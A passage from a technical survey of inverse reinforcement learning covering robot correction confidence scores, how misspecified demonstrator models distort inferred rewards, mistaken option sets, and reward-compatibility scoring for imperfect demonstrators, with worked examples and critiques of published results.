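The reduced update can't teach the robot a missing feature, but it keeps the robot from spoiling the weights it already has. In an example from the paper, the robot's only feature is distance from the table, and a person keeps trying to turn the cup upright. With a fixed β, the robot treats these pushes as evidence about the table, and its path starts to oscillate. The reduced update changes the table weight much less, and the path stays smooth.

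Participants also noticed less unintended learning with the reduced update (p = 0.0046), but reported no significant difference in whether the robot completed the task (p = 0.348) or understood what they wanted (p = 0.46). The paper reports F(1,7) = 9.15 for unintended learning, which would correspond to a p-value of about 0.02. That is still below the usual threshold of 0.05, but it is weaker evidence than the published p-value of 0.0046 would be.

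The study gives good evidence that the score can prevent harmful learning in these tasks, though the conditions were favourable. The robot's example pushes came from the earlier test, where people had also corrected the cup's height and angle, so they included the same kinds of correction that the robot would later fail to interpret. A different missing feature might produce pushes with different scores. The result also depends on people being able to keep correcting the robot as it changed its path, so it doesn't establish that the score improves what a robot learns from a fixed set of demonstrations.

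### Extensions to richer objectives

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only simple movement tasks with a few features. Later papers used the score with more complex objectives, but none of those discussed here repeated the demonstration study.

Zurek and colleagues used the score to help a person steer a robot arm. The robot had a list of tasks, and the cost function for each could be a neural network learned from demonstrations. The person had full control when β̂ for the most likely task was 1 or less. Above 1, the person's share of control was 1/β̂, so a β̂ of 4 gave them a quarter.

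Eleven people used a keyboard to steer a simulated arm. The researchers compared confidence-based sharing with a method in which the robot took more control as the arm approached the goal the robot had predicted. When people attempted tasks that weren't on the list, confidence-based sharing required less effort (p = 0.0005) and led to smaller errors (p = 0.005). When the goal was on the list, it was no worse than the other method within margins the researchers specified. This is better evidence that the score does no harm than a non-significant difference would be.

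These results support the main finding of the corrections study in a different setting. But the robot still had only a few tasks to choose from, which made it more likely that none would fit than if its hypothesis space had been flexible. Zurek and colleagues also warn that extremely noisy behavior on a known task might look like an attempt at a new one.

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) proposes learning rewards without predefined features, so the robot isn't limited to a misspecified set. This removes one cause of low confidence, but a flexible reward can fit the demonstrations without matching what the person wants. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, give the example of a person who demonstrates keeping a cup away from a laptop. From one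 demonstration, the robot could also conclude that she wants the cup upright or likes curved paths.

The experiments in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* show how this can affect the learned reward. The researchers trained a neural network on up to ten demonstrations, giving it the known features and the positions of the robot's joints and nearby objects. They compared it with a method in which a person teaches the missing feature separately, by moving the arm from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak. For the laptop, the arm starts above it and moves away. Teaching the feature separately produced rewards closer to the true one, and the results improved steadily with more data, while the network's did not. The network was flexible enough to represent the missing feature, but the demonstrations didn't contain enough information to identify it.

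Neither of these feature-learning papers measures how reliably the score detects a missing feature.

The score can also be low when the robot has the right feature but learned it in a different setting. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) considers a robot that learned to avoid a laptop in one position and then encounters it in another. A person pushes the arm away from the laptop, but the learned feature still responds to the old position, so it can't explain the push. If the robot treated this as a missing feature, it would learn a second laptop feature.

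Their method moves the planned and corrected paths back to where the laptop used to be and recomputes β̂ for each feature. In a simulated example with a laptop and a vase, the push reduced the laptop feature from 20.13 to 18.6 on the shifted paths, so the laptop feature explained the push well. The vase feature was zero on both paths, as it would have been without a push, so it got a low β̂. The robot then moved the laptop feature to the new position. It would have asked for a new feature only if none of the shifted ones had explained the push.

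This is an illustration on a simulated arm without a user study, and it assumes that each push concerns only one feature. Like the original score, the method can't distinguish faulty features from a wrong demonstrator model.

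## How a wrong model of the demonstrator distorts the inferred reward

Low situational confidence can mean that the person was careless, that the robot lacks a feature or that the demonstrator model is wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the robot can't determine which from behaviour alone, however much it records.

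### One policy, many rewards

They describe a person by a pair (p, R). R is her reward, and p, the planner, is a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner includes all her skills, habits and mistakes. To set aside the problem of limited data, they assume the learner knows her whole policy π and the environment. The learner then looks for a pair with p(R) = π.

Every possible reward belongs to such a pair, because one planner ignores the reward and always returns π. The proof is trivial, but it means that the policy rules out no reward at all until the learner assumes something about the planner. In the kitchen, for example, several pairs fit the five high arcs:

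| Reward | Way of choosing | Probability of five high arcs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Boltzmann-rational, β = 1 | 0.09% |
| Anything | Picks a path at random | 0.4% |
| Keep the cup away from her body | Boltzmann-rational, with the arc worth 4 more than either other path | 84% |
| Stay close to the table | Picks the best path she can manage, but a stiff shoulder allows only the arc | 100% |
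| Stay close to the table | β = −5, so she usually picks the worst path | 97% |

The laptop hypothesis fits badly, which is what situational confidence detects. The other rows are noise, a missing feature and two wrong demonstrator models. More high arcs would count against noise, but a slightly stronger wish to protect her body would explain them as well as the stiff shoulder does. Watching her in more kitchens wouldn't necessarily help either, since some pair fits whatever she does there. In probabilistic terms, the likelihood of a reward is

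P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

where the sum runs over planners. It has no value until someone supplies P(p).

Armstrong and Mindermann adapt an earlier theorem to show how much regret this ignorance could cause. Whatever policy the learner follows, its regret under some reward is at least half of the largest regret possible. This is because a policy's regrets under any reward and its negative add up to the gap between the best and worst policies, so at least one of the two regrets is half the gap or more.

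It may seem that the learner should simply prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair, and find that three useless pairs do very well:

- a planner that always returns π, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else
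- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward

Many pairs of a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour, produce the same policy π. Some of these pairs take little more than a description of π to specify. No pair can be much shorter, because a short program can recover π from any of them. Armstrong and Mindermann expect the pair that matches our own judgement of the person's biases to be longer. Reversing the sign of the reward in that pair, and having the planner reverse it back, leaves π unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish someone who wants the cup near the table from someone who wants the opposite and reliably acts against her own wishes.

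This part of the argument is only semi-formal. A program's length depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could encode the sensible pair as a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that their conclusion holds for reasonable languages, but nobody has settled which languages are reasonable.

They conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the reward or the planner that observation can't supply. People often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, which suggests that they share such assumptions. Ghosal and colleagues make one when they measure β in a separate session, because they assume that people pursue the reward they have been told to pursue. Learning the demonstrator model from data also requires a normative assumption.

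### Which errors in the model are harmless

Most IRL methods make the necessary assumption by fixing a model of the demonstrator. This model will be wrong to some extent, so in practice it matters how wrong it can be before the inferred reward suffers. Skalse and Abate (2023) define this precisely in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

Let f be the model that the learner assumes and g the way the person really behaves. Both are functions from rewards to policies. If her true reward is R\*, the learner observes the policy g(R\*) and looks for a reward R_h with f(R_h) = g(R\*). This describes a learner with unlimited data. The model f is robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

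1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent, so the learner ends up with a reward equivalent to the true one.
2. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent, so the learner would also succeed if its model were right.
3. f can produce every policy that g can, so the learner never observes behaviour it considers impossible.
4. f and g are different.

Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence between rewards. The weaker standard requires only that two rewards have the same optimal policies, while the stronger requires that they rank all policies in the same order.

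They apply the definition to three models of the demonstrator. An optimal demonstrator takes only the best actions. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses single actions according to Ramachandran and Amir's version of the formula. A maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator maximises her expected reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour, equal to α times the entropy of her choice at each step.

| Assumed model | Errors it tolerates if optimal policies must match | Errors it tolerates if the whole order must match |
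|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None; it fails even when the model is right |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and her most likely actions are the optimal ones | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but they have no simple description | A wrong α |

The Boltzmann-rational model is therefore the safest of the three, provided that the demonstrator is never more likely to choose a worse action than the best one. A demonstrator who values variety can break this condition. Suppose door A leads to a payment of 1 and door B leads to a free choice among ten payments of 0.5. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 chooses door A about 1.6 times as often as door B. A demonstrator who follows maximum causal entropy with α = 1 and no discounting values the choice behind door B at an extra log 10, or about 2.3, so she chooses door B about six times as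 often as door A. A learner that assumes she is Boltzmann-rational will infer that the payments behind door B are about 1.8 higher than the payment behind door A, when they are 0.5 lower.

A wrong β seems harmless when the learner has unlimited data and a free choice of rewards, because the learner can compensate by rescaling the reward, which doesn't change how it ranks policies. A learner with only a few demonstrations, or with weights of fixed length, can't compensate this way, which explains why Ghosal and colleagues found that a wrong β could damage inference badly.

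Skalse and Abate also prove that if inferring a reward from a policy is vulnerable to a wrong model of the demonstrator, inferring it from anything computed from that policy is vulnerable too. For example, if two people's policies mislead the learner, it can't correct the error by using paths sampled from those policies.

### A small change in behaviour can reverse the reward

Equivalence is all-or-nothing, so it can't distinguish a small error in the reward from a large one. In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate instead measure the distance between the inferred reward and the true one. A model is ε-robust if this distance is never more than ε on their halved STARC scale, where 0 means the two rewards rank policies in the same order and 1 means they rank them in the opposite order.

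Their first theorem applies to any model that gives two rewards the same policy only when the distance between them is zero. The Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy models qualify. Such a model f is ε-robust to g exactly when

g(R) = f(t(R)) for every reward R

where t is some function that moves no reward by more than ε, and g differs from f. In other words, the person must behave exactly as the model predicts for some reward close to hers. The optimal-demonstrator model doesn't qualify, and below a certain ε it tolerates no misspecification at all, except in the trivial case of one state and two actions.

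This condition is complete but hard to apply, because nobody knows g. We want to know whether a model is safe as long as its predictions are nearly right. We call g a δ-perturbation of f if, for every reward, the policies f and g produce differ by at most δ. Skalse and Abate prove that f is ε-robust to every δ-perturbation that produces only policies f can produce if and only if f has a property they call separation, meaning that f maps any two rewards more than ε apart to policies more than δ apart.

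To prove this, suppose that R₁ and R₂ are more than ε apart but lead to policies within δ of each other. A person could behave as f predicts, except that she follows the policy for R₂ when her reward is R₁, and the policy for R₁ when it is R₂. She never departs from the model by more than δ, but the learner infers the wrong reward in both cases. Conversely, if f does separate rewards, then a policy within δ of f(R\*) can only lead the learner to a reward within ε of R\*.

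No continuous model has this property. More exactly, suppose the candidates include every reward of some fixed L2 norm, and small changes in the reward cause only small changes in the policy, measured by Euclidean distance or something similar. Then rewards up to a distance of 1 apart can lead to policies that are arbitrarily close together. Both the Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy models are continuous.

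Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between two paths. The low path is worth 10.01 to her and the path around the laptop is worth 10.00. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she takes the low path 50.25% of the time. If a slight habit lowers this to 49.75%, the learner infers a reward of 10.00 for the low path and 10.01 for the other. This reverses her preference, so the STARC distance is 1. Both reward functions are large, but almost all of their size is a constant that doesn't affect the choice, so requiring the candidates to be large doesn't prevent this error.

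The stakes in the example are as small as 0.01 only if β is 1. With β = 0.001, a difference of 10 between the paths produces the same 50.25%. The theorem wouldn't apply if all the candidates had the same size after the irrelevant constant was removed, but then the learner would have to know how strong the person's preferences are compared with her noise. Sampling error would be an obstacle even without the habit, because it would take about 150,000 recorded choices for a 95% confidence interval to exclude an even split.

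### Errors in the discount rate and the transitions

A demonstrator model also includes assumptions about how much the person discounts later rewards and what she expects her actions to do. In 2023, Skalse and Abate proved that almost no natural model guarantees the right optimal policies if either assumption is wrong. Their 2024 results show that even nearly correct assumptions don't guarantee a small error, contrary to their earlier expectation.

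The theorem on discounting covers every model that potential shaping leaves unchanged, including the three standard ones. If all rewards are candidates and the choice of action matters in at least one state, then a learner with the wrong discount factor isn't ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, however close that factor is to the correct one.

Suppose a person can go straight to her destination or take a two-step detour. Rewards on the second step count for less because of the discount.

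| Reward function | Direct route | First step of detour | Second step of detour | Value of detour at discount 0.90 | Value of detour at discount 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 900 | −1,000 | 0 | 10 |

If the demonstrator's discount factor is 0.90, she behaves the same way under both reward functions, going straight if she is optimal. At 0.89, function B makes the detour the better route, so a robot that plans with 0.89 can't tell from her behaviour which route to take. Halving the gap between the discount factors doesn't help, because doubling the two detour rewards restores the effect.

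The limit of 0.5 comes from the triangle inequality. Without the 5 for the direct route, function B and its negative both make her indifferent at 0.90, so she behaves identically under either. At 0.89 they rank the routes in opposite orders, so the distance between them is 1. The learner infers the same reward in both cases, and that reward must be at least 0.5 from one of them. Under the paper's definition, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. This is still a serious error, but the paper overstates it by calling it nearly orthogonal, since orthogonal rewards are about 0.71 apart.

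The same limit applies to a wrong model of the transitions. Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery grid, where a person who steps right is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. It is easy to construct two rewards with the property they describe. Reward A gives 1 for all three moves. Reward B gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal. Moves to the left have the opposite values, and moving straight up or down earns nothing. On the slippery grid, stepping right earns 1 on average under both rewards, so the person behaves the same way. On a dry grid, where she always moves straight, stepping right earns 1 under A and −1 under B.

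The problems in these examples come as much from reusing a reward under new conditions as from misjudging the person. Even with a correct model of her on the slippery grid, we couldn't determine whether she would like moving straight right on a dry one. More generally, according to the 2023 paper, none of the standard models guarantees the right optimal policies under new transitions or a new discount factor, whether or not the model is misspecified.

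Restricting the candidate rewards can remove such cases. For instance, if only one transition can have a non-zero reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal. In the detour example, a known limit of 10 on the reward for any single step would rule out reward function B. But a restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it. A short list of features gives some protection against a wrong discount factor because it excludes many strange rewards, but it is also more likely to omit a feature that the true reward depends on.

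These results all describe the worst case. A single bad pair of rewards is enough to make a model fail, even if the inference would succeed for nearly every reward a person might have. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the analysis to a set of likely rewards. If the true reward is in that set with 95% probability, the learner always picks a reward from the set, and the model is robust on it, then the guarantee holds with at least 95% probability. They leave open whether hyperbolic discounting, the pattern behind the earlier procrastination example, leads to similar problems.

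### When better models give better rewards

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, though it begins with a negative result. Its learner chooses the reward parameters θ that make the recorded actions most probable under its model of the person. The paper measures the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's choices and the model's predictions, and the reward error by the squared distance between the learned and true parameters.

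For continuous actions, they prove that a tiny model error can cause a large reward error. Given any recording and any assumed model, there is a demonstrator whose most likely actions are exactly the recorded ones and whose divergence from the model is arbitrarily small in every state and under every reward, but whose true parameters are far from the learned ones. The theorem puts the squared error above half of the largest squared distance between any two parameter settings. That is slightly too strong, because an estimate in the middle of a range is off by at most half the range's width, so its squared error is at most a quarter of the maximum.

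The construction raises the demonstrator's probability density only for one reward and only in tiny intervals around the recorded actions. In the example, actions and parameters both run from 0 to 1. The demonstrator's true parameter is close to 0, but for parameters that low she greatly overestimates the value of actions in a tiny interval around 1. A recording of action 1 therefore leads the learner to infer a parameter close to 1. If the interval is narrow enough, the policy as a whole hardly changes.

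Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since the demonstrator's bias has to match the recording exactly. The demonstrator would also almost never repeat those actions, because the intervals contain so little probability. Skalse and Abate's swapped policies are less unusual, because a slight habit can produce the same effect in someone who is nearly indifferent.

The positive result requires strong log-concavity. For each action, the logarithm of its probability, plotted against θ, must curve downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Under this assumption,

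average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is the divergence at the true reward, averaged over the states that the person visits.

With unlimited data, the model at the true parameters fits the data worse than a perfect model would by exactly D, so moving to other parameters can improve the fit by at most D. Because the fit curves by at least c, the learned parameters must be close to the true ones when D is small. Hong and colleagues assume log-concavity for both the person and the model, but this argument needs it only for the model, which an analyst can inspect.

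The bound on the squared error is proportional to D, so cutting D to a hundredth of its value cuts the bound on the error itself only to a tenth. The value of c matters just as much. For the kitchen robot's Boltzmann model of whole paths, c is β² times the smallest variance, among the paths that the model predicts, of any linear combination of features whose coefficient vector has unit length. If two features almost always change together, or β is low, then c is close to zero and the bound is very loose.

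Hong and colleagues explain log-concavity as meaning that an action which has become less attractive as θ rises can't become attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. But a sensible person can violate this condition, as in their 3 × 3 grid counterexample, where going up is the best action when θ is below 4 or above 6 but not in between. This can happen when the same first step leads to two goals, one that improves as θ rises and one that gets worse.

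They also bound D for two particular biases. With a wrong discount factor, for example, it is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (gap between the discount factors) / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*)]

where γ̃ is the learner's discount factor and γ\* is the person's. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and factors of 0.90 and 0.89, this is about 7.3. A divergence that large would mean that the person's typical actions were over a thousand times as probable in reality as in the model. The formula establishes that the divergence goes to zero with the gap, but it doesn't guarantee that a gap of 0.01 is small enough.

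### Experiments with biased demonstrators

Hong and colleagues tested how errors grow in practice. On three small grids, an agent could go past lava to a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. Its moves went astray 30% of the time. The learner had to infer the goal's value from a demonstrator who either underestimated the risk of going astray or discounted the future too much. An overconfident demonstrator heads for the dangerous goal more often, which makes the goal look more valuable, while a short-sighted one prefers the waypoint.

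They repeated the experiment in Lunar Lander, a game where the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position. The simulated demonstrators either misjudged how strongly their engines pushed sideways or had not finished learning the game. In both settings, the reward error grew less than proportionally with the divergence, and a small divergence never produced a large error.

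Ten people then played a version with a few discrete actions. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the pooled recordings and treated it as the true human policy. They started with a learner that assumed near-optimal play, then gradually mixed the imitated policy into its model of the players. The error in the inferred reward fell as that model improved.

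This is encouraging, but the test was easier than the general problem. The learner had to infer only one number in each experiment, so different rewards were unlikely to explain the same behaviour. The models also improved by moving directly towards the right answer, since the final mixture was the human policy itself. Research on human biases, by contrast, may correct one error while leaving another that used to cancel it. The imitated policy also represented an average player, who may differ from every individual.

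### How the two conclusions fit together

The theorems are compatible because they measure different errors over different sets of rewards. The earlier choice between two paths satisfies both. Let θ be the reward of the low path minus the reward of the other. The true value is 0.01 and the learned value is −0.01, so the squared error is 0.0004. The divergence is 0.00005 and c is about 0.25, so Hong and colleagues' bound is also about 0.0004. The error is therefore small by their measure, but it is the largest possible by STARC because the preference between the paths is reversed.

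The appropriate measure depends on how the robot will use the learned reward. If the robot uses it only for this choice, and β is known, confusing two almost equal paths does almost no harm. If the robot combines it with other rewards, or makes the same choice where much more depends on it, the direction of the learned reward matters.

The disagreement over discounting has another source. In the detour example, adding 900 to the first step and subtracting 1,000 from the second doesn't affect behaviour at a discount factor of 0.90. If both numbers are free parameters, changing them in that proportion leaves the fit unchanged, so c is zero and Hong and colleagues' bound doesn't apply. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one parameter setting fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real problems, that log-concavity is hard to interpret, and that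 distance between parameters gives little information about behaviour.

The optimistic result is therefore most useful when a reward has a few parameters, each with a clear effect on the recorded behaviour. A flexible reward, such as a neural network over states, is closer to the pessimistic case. The guarantees do not cover a missing feature in either case, because both analyses assume that the true reward is among the candidates.

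### Mistakes about the person's options

The demonstrator model may be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. Freedman and colleagues imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she notices only its flashy packaging. A robot that thinks she also considered a cheaper, larger packet will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

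They sort such mistakes by how the person's options compare with the set the robot assumes, and by whether the person had the best option from either set. In the grid-world simulations mentioned earlier, they tried 24 pairs of sets for each kind of mistake, and the person always picked the best path available to her. Regret here is the true reward lost compared with a robot that knows her real options, so a negative value means the mistake helped.

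| Robot's assumed options | Did the person have the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of hers | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of hers and others | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of hers and others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of hers and others | No | 0.23 |
| Some of hers and others | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes didn't change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. The high average in the last row comes from a few extreme cases, the worst of which had a regret of 24.7.

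The first two rows mirror each other because, when the person would pick the same option from either set, swapping the two sets turns a harmful mistake into an equally helpful one. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if both orders are equally likely. The mistakes are harmless only on average over both orders, so an analyst who knows that the robot's set is too small can't rely on this result.

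The division between the rows also fits the 2023 theorem on Boltzmann rationality, which allows for many errors as long as the person's most likely action is the best one. A person who doesn't have the best option available can't meet that condition.

The inference can reverse in the kitchen example. Suppose the person wants the cup close to the table, but her shoulder allows only the high arc, 3 units from the table, or a higher path at 4 units. She chooses the arc. The robot assumes β = 1 and considers two hypotheses with equal prior probability, that she wants the cup close to the table (a weight of −1 on distance) or far from it (+1).

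| Distances of the paths the robot considers | Probability that she wants the cup close |
|---|---|
| 3 and 4 (her real options) | 73% |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 27% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 12% |

When the robot adds the two lower paths, her choice looks poor for someone who likes the table. When it also leaves out the path at 4, her choice is the worst in its set, and the robot concludes with some confidence that she wanted the opposite. Freedman and colleagues point out that the person's choice can be the worst in the robot's set only when the robot has omitted some of her options and she lacks the best option. If the robot includes all her options and at least two of them differ in value, its set always contains something worse than her choice.

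They suggest giving the robot a large set of paths for this reason. But when the robot also infers β, the extra paths should be ones the person might plausibly have considered, because extremely high-cost paths can hide a missing feature, as in the earlier three-trajectory example.

A robot can infer the wrong reward if it assumes that a person chose from a larger set of paths than she actually considered, even when the larger set is plausible. Freedman and colleagues tested a case in which the person thought that every path had to finish at the goal, because the word "goal" suggests an ending. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several and also considered a path that avoided the lava without reaching the goal. The person never thought of that path, so she demonstrated a long one that crossed lava to the goal. The robot took this as evidence that she had rejected the safer path,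 and its regret was 0.67.

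## Learning from fixed demonstrations that the available models do not fit

An analyst may need to learn from a recording despite knowing from the start that no available reward or demonstrator model fits it. The analyst can measure how close each candidate reward comes to explaining the behaviour, or use information from outside the recording.

### Grading a reward by the demonstrator's shortfall

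Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, score a candidate reward r by how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour under it:

noncompatibility(r) = J\*(r) − J_E(r)

J\*(r) is the highest expected total reward any policy can achieve under r, and J_E(r) is what the demonstrator's policy achieves. The score is therefore the demonstrator's regret if r were her true reward. It is zero when she acts optimally for r, and a higher score means a worse fit.

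In one example, a person who can have a muffin, a cake or a soup takes the muffin. One candidate reward gives 0.99 to the muffin, 1 to the cake and 0 to the soup. Another gives 1 to the cake and 0 to the muffin and the soup. The feasible reward set used in earlier theory contains only the rewards that make the demonstrated policy exactly optimal, so it excludes both candidates. The first candidate has a noncompatibility score of 0.01 and the second has a score of 1, which matches the intuition that a person with the first reward might well eat a muffin.

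The score also shows that a feature is missing in the kitchen example. For the person who always chooses the high arc, the noncompatibility is 2 if she cares only about the table and 1 if she cares only about the laptop. Any mixture whose weights add up to −1 scores at least 1, because going around the laptop is better than the arc on both features. With β fixed at 1, the posterior gave the laptop hypothesis a probability of over 99%, but that hypothesis has a noncompatibility of 1, which is half the gap between its best and worst paths.

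This calculation doesn't need an inverse temperature, but it is closely related to situational confidence. In Zurek and colleagues' approximation, the inferred β for a complete demonstration is inversely proportional to the same shortfall.

Lazzati and colleagues also cover imperfect demonstrators. If the analyst knows that the demonstrator falls short of the best by between L and U, a hypothesis's score is the distance from her shortfall under that hypothesis to that range. With a range of 0.5 to 1.5, the laptop hypothesis scores 0 and the table hypothesis scores 0.5. If the analyst is unsure about L and U, they suggest accepting rewards with somewhat higher scores.

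### Computing the score

Grading rewards is easier than finding the exact feasible set. Suppose a person faces 1,000 equally likely situations and chooses between the same two actions in each. One action is worth θ, which is between −1 and 1, and the other is worth 0. If she always takes the first action, every θ from 0 to 1 is feasible. If she takes the other action in just one situation, only θ = 0 is feasible. An analyst who has not seen that situation will wrongly conclude that every θ from 0 to 1 is feasible, but will underestimate the noncompatibility of θ = 1 by only 0.001.

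Lazzati and colleagues use this construction to prove that learning the exact set can require at least as many observations of the expert as there are states. This holds even in linear environments, where the rewards and transitions are weighted sums of known features, and even if the analyst can ask what the expert would do in any state.

Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, avoids this requirement by estimating the score of one candidate reward at a time.

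1. Explore the environment without a reward, until there is enough data to plan for any reward.
2. Add up the candidate reward along each demonstration and take the average, which estimates J_E(r).
3. Plan with the exploration data to estimate J\*(r).
4. Subtract, and accept the reward if the difference is below a chosen threshold.

The guarantee covers tasks of H steps with a single starting state and rewards between −1 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated scores of all candidates are within ε of the true scores. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this requires the following numbers of runs, up to a constant:

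| Environment | Demonstrations | Exploratory runs |
|---|---|---|
| S states and A actions | H³SA log(1/δ) / ε² | H³SA (S + log(1/δ)) / ε² |
| Linear, with d features | H³d log(1/δ) / ε² | H⁵d (d + log(1/δ)) / ε² |

The requirement for linear environments doesn't depend on the number of states, so it can remain manageable when that number is very large. If the algorithm uses the intended threshold, it correctly sorts every reward whose true score is more than ε from that threshold.

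These numbers are large for recordings of people. The proof relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes nothing about how much the demonstrations vary within their possible range. For one candidate reward and a task whose total reward lies between 0 and 10, the inequality bounds the error in the person's estimated average reward at 3.9 with 12 demonstrations and 0.43 with 1,000, at 95% confidence. The estimate may be much more accurate than this guarantee when the person behaves consistently.

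### When nobody can explore

CATY-IRL requires exploration, which may be impossible or dangerous. Lazzati and colleagues prove that without exploration, even unlimited recordings may not determine the noncompatibility score. In their example, a person always takes the same one of two actions. Because she never takes the other, the recordings can't show whether it leads to the same place or to one with a reward of 1. Her noncompatibility score is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

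They therefore compute two scores from fixed data, the best and worst cases over every transition function that agrees with the recorded part of the environment. In the example, these are 0 and 1. The offline algorithm, CATY-OFF-IRL, can also use a second recording of someone who tried more actions. It needs more data when some recorded actions are rare, and it works only in environments with a small number of states.

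A reward that passes on its worst-case score would also pass if the transitions were fully known, and a reward that passes with known transitions would also pass on its best-case score. The paper prints this ordering in reverse.

If the only data come from a demonstrator who always takes the same action in each state, requiring a worst-case score of exactly zero leaves only reward functions that give her action the highest immediate reward in every state she visited. Under these functions, she never gives up immediate reward for a later benefit, much as in one of the useless explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann found to be as simple as any other. A threshold above zero allows more sensible reward functions but also accepts some misfit.

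### A constant reward fits any behaviour

Any constant reward, such as the all-zero reward that Ziebart and colleagues mention, makes all behaviour optimal, so its noncompatibility is always zero. An analyst who searches all possible rewards for the best fit can therefore always return a constant reward without learning anything.

Small rewards have a similar advantage. Changing the weight on the laptop from −1 to −0.01 leaves the person's preferences the same but cuts the noncompatibility from 1 to 0.01. For rewards that are never negative, Lazzati and colleagues consider using the ratio J_E(r)/J\*(r) instead. Scaling the reward does not change this ratio, but adding a constant does. In the muffin example, the reward that gives 1 only to the cake has a ratio of 0, and adding 10 to every option's reward raises the ratio to 10/11, or about 0.91. A constant reward still has the highest possible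 ratio, 1.

The analyst could instead divide the noncompatibility by the gap between the best and worst policies, as Skalse and colleagues do with regret. The laptop hypothesis then scores 50% and the table hypothesis 100%, whatever their scale. A constant reward gives zero divided by zero, so the analyst would have to exclude it explicitly. The analyst could also exclude it by assuming that the demonstrator falls short of optimal by at least some amount. If that amount is 0.5, a constant reward scores 0.5 rather than 0. But if the assumption is false, the true reward gets the same penalty.

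Excluding constant rewards is not enough, because a reward of 1 for whatever the person did and 0 for everything else fits just as well. A low score is informative only if the hypothesis space is small enough that some behaviour would have scored high. The kitchen robot's table and laptop features meet this condition, since no weighting that penalises either one makes the high arc best. If the robot had a separate feature for each path, it could fit any choice of path perfectly.

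Making the reward unique does not solve this problem. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) estimates an exact reward from recorded behaviour without a model of the transitions. It assumes a maximum-entropy demonstrator and an "anchor action" whose reward is already known in every state. If rewards are otherwise unrestricted, these assumptions determine a single reward for any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. That reward fits perfectly whether or not the person is a maximum-entropy demonstrator, so the fit can't test that assumption.

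A reward with a small, informative score may still be unsafe to optimise. Another possible reward for the person who chose the muffin gives 0.99 to the muffin, 0 to the cake and 1 to the soup. Its noncompatibility is 0.01, the same as when the cake was worth 1 and the soup 0. A robot ordering lunch would bring her soup under this reward and cake under the earlier one, although her choice of the muffin doesn't show which of the two she prefers.

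Lazzati and colleagues give a condition that would be sufficient: every nearly optimal policy under the learned reward must take the same actions in the same states about as often as the demonstrator did. Optimising the reward then can't lead far from what she did. A constant reward fails this test because it makes every policy optimal. The condition is demanding, and it protects only against errors in the environment where she demonstrated the task.

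### Combining several imperfect demonstrators

Demonstrations may come from several people, none of whom did the task well. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) ask the analyst to set an upper limit on how far each person falls short of the best possible performance. They keep every reward function under which each person's shortfall is within that person's limit. The rewards cannot be negative and must add up to 1 over all states and actions. Each limit is a linear constraint, so standard linear programming can search these reward functions when the state space is small.

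A small made-up example shows what an analyst can and can't determine from the limits. A person faces one of two choices, with equal probability. Each has a right option, worth 0.5, and a wrong one, worth 0. Someone who is always right earns 0.5. Ann is right only at the first choice and Ben only at the second, so each earns 0.25 on average. The analyst correctly declares that each falls short of 0.5 by at most 0.25.

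| Candidate reward | Ann's shortfall | Ben's shortfall | Advantage over someone always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Everything on the first right option | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Right and wrong swapped | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Same reward for every option | 0 | 0 | 0 |

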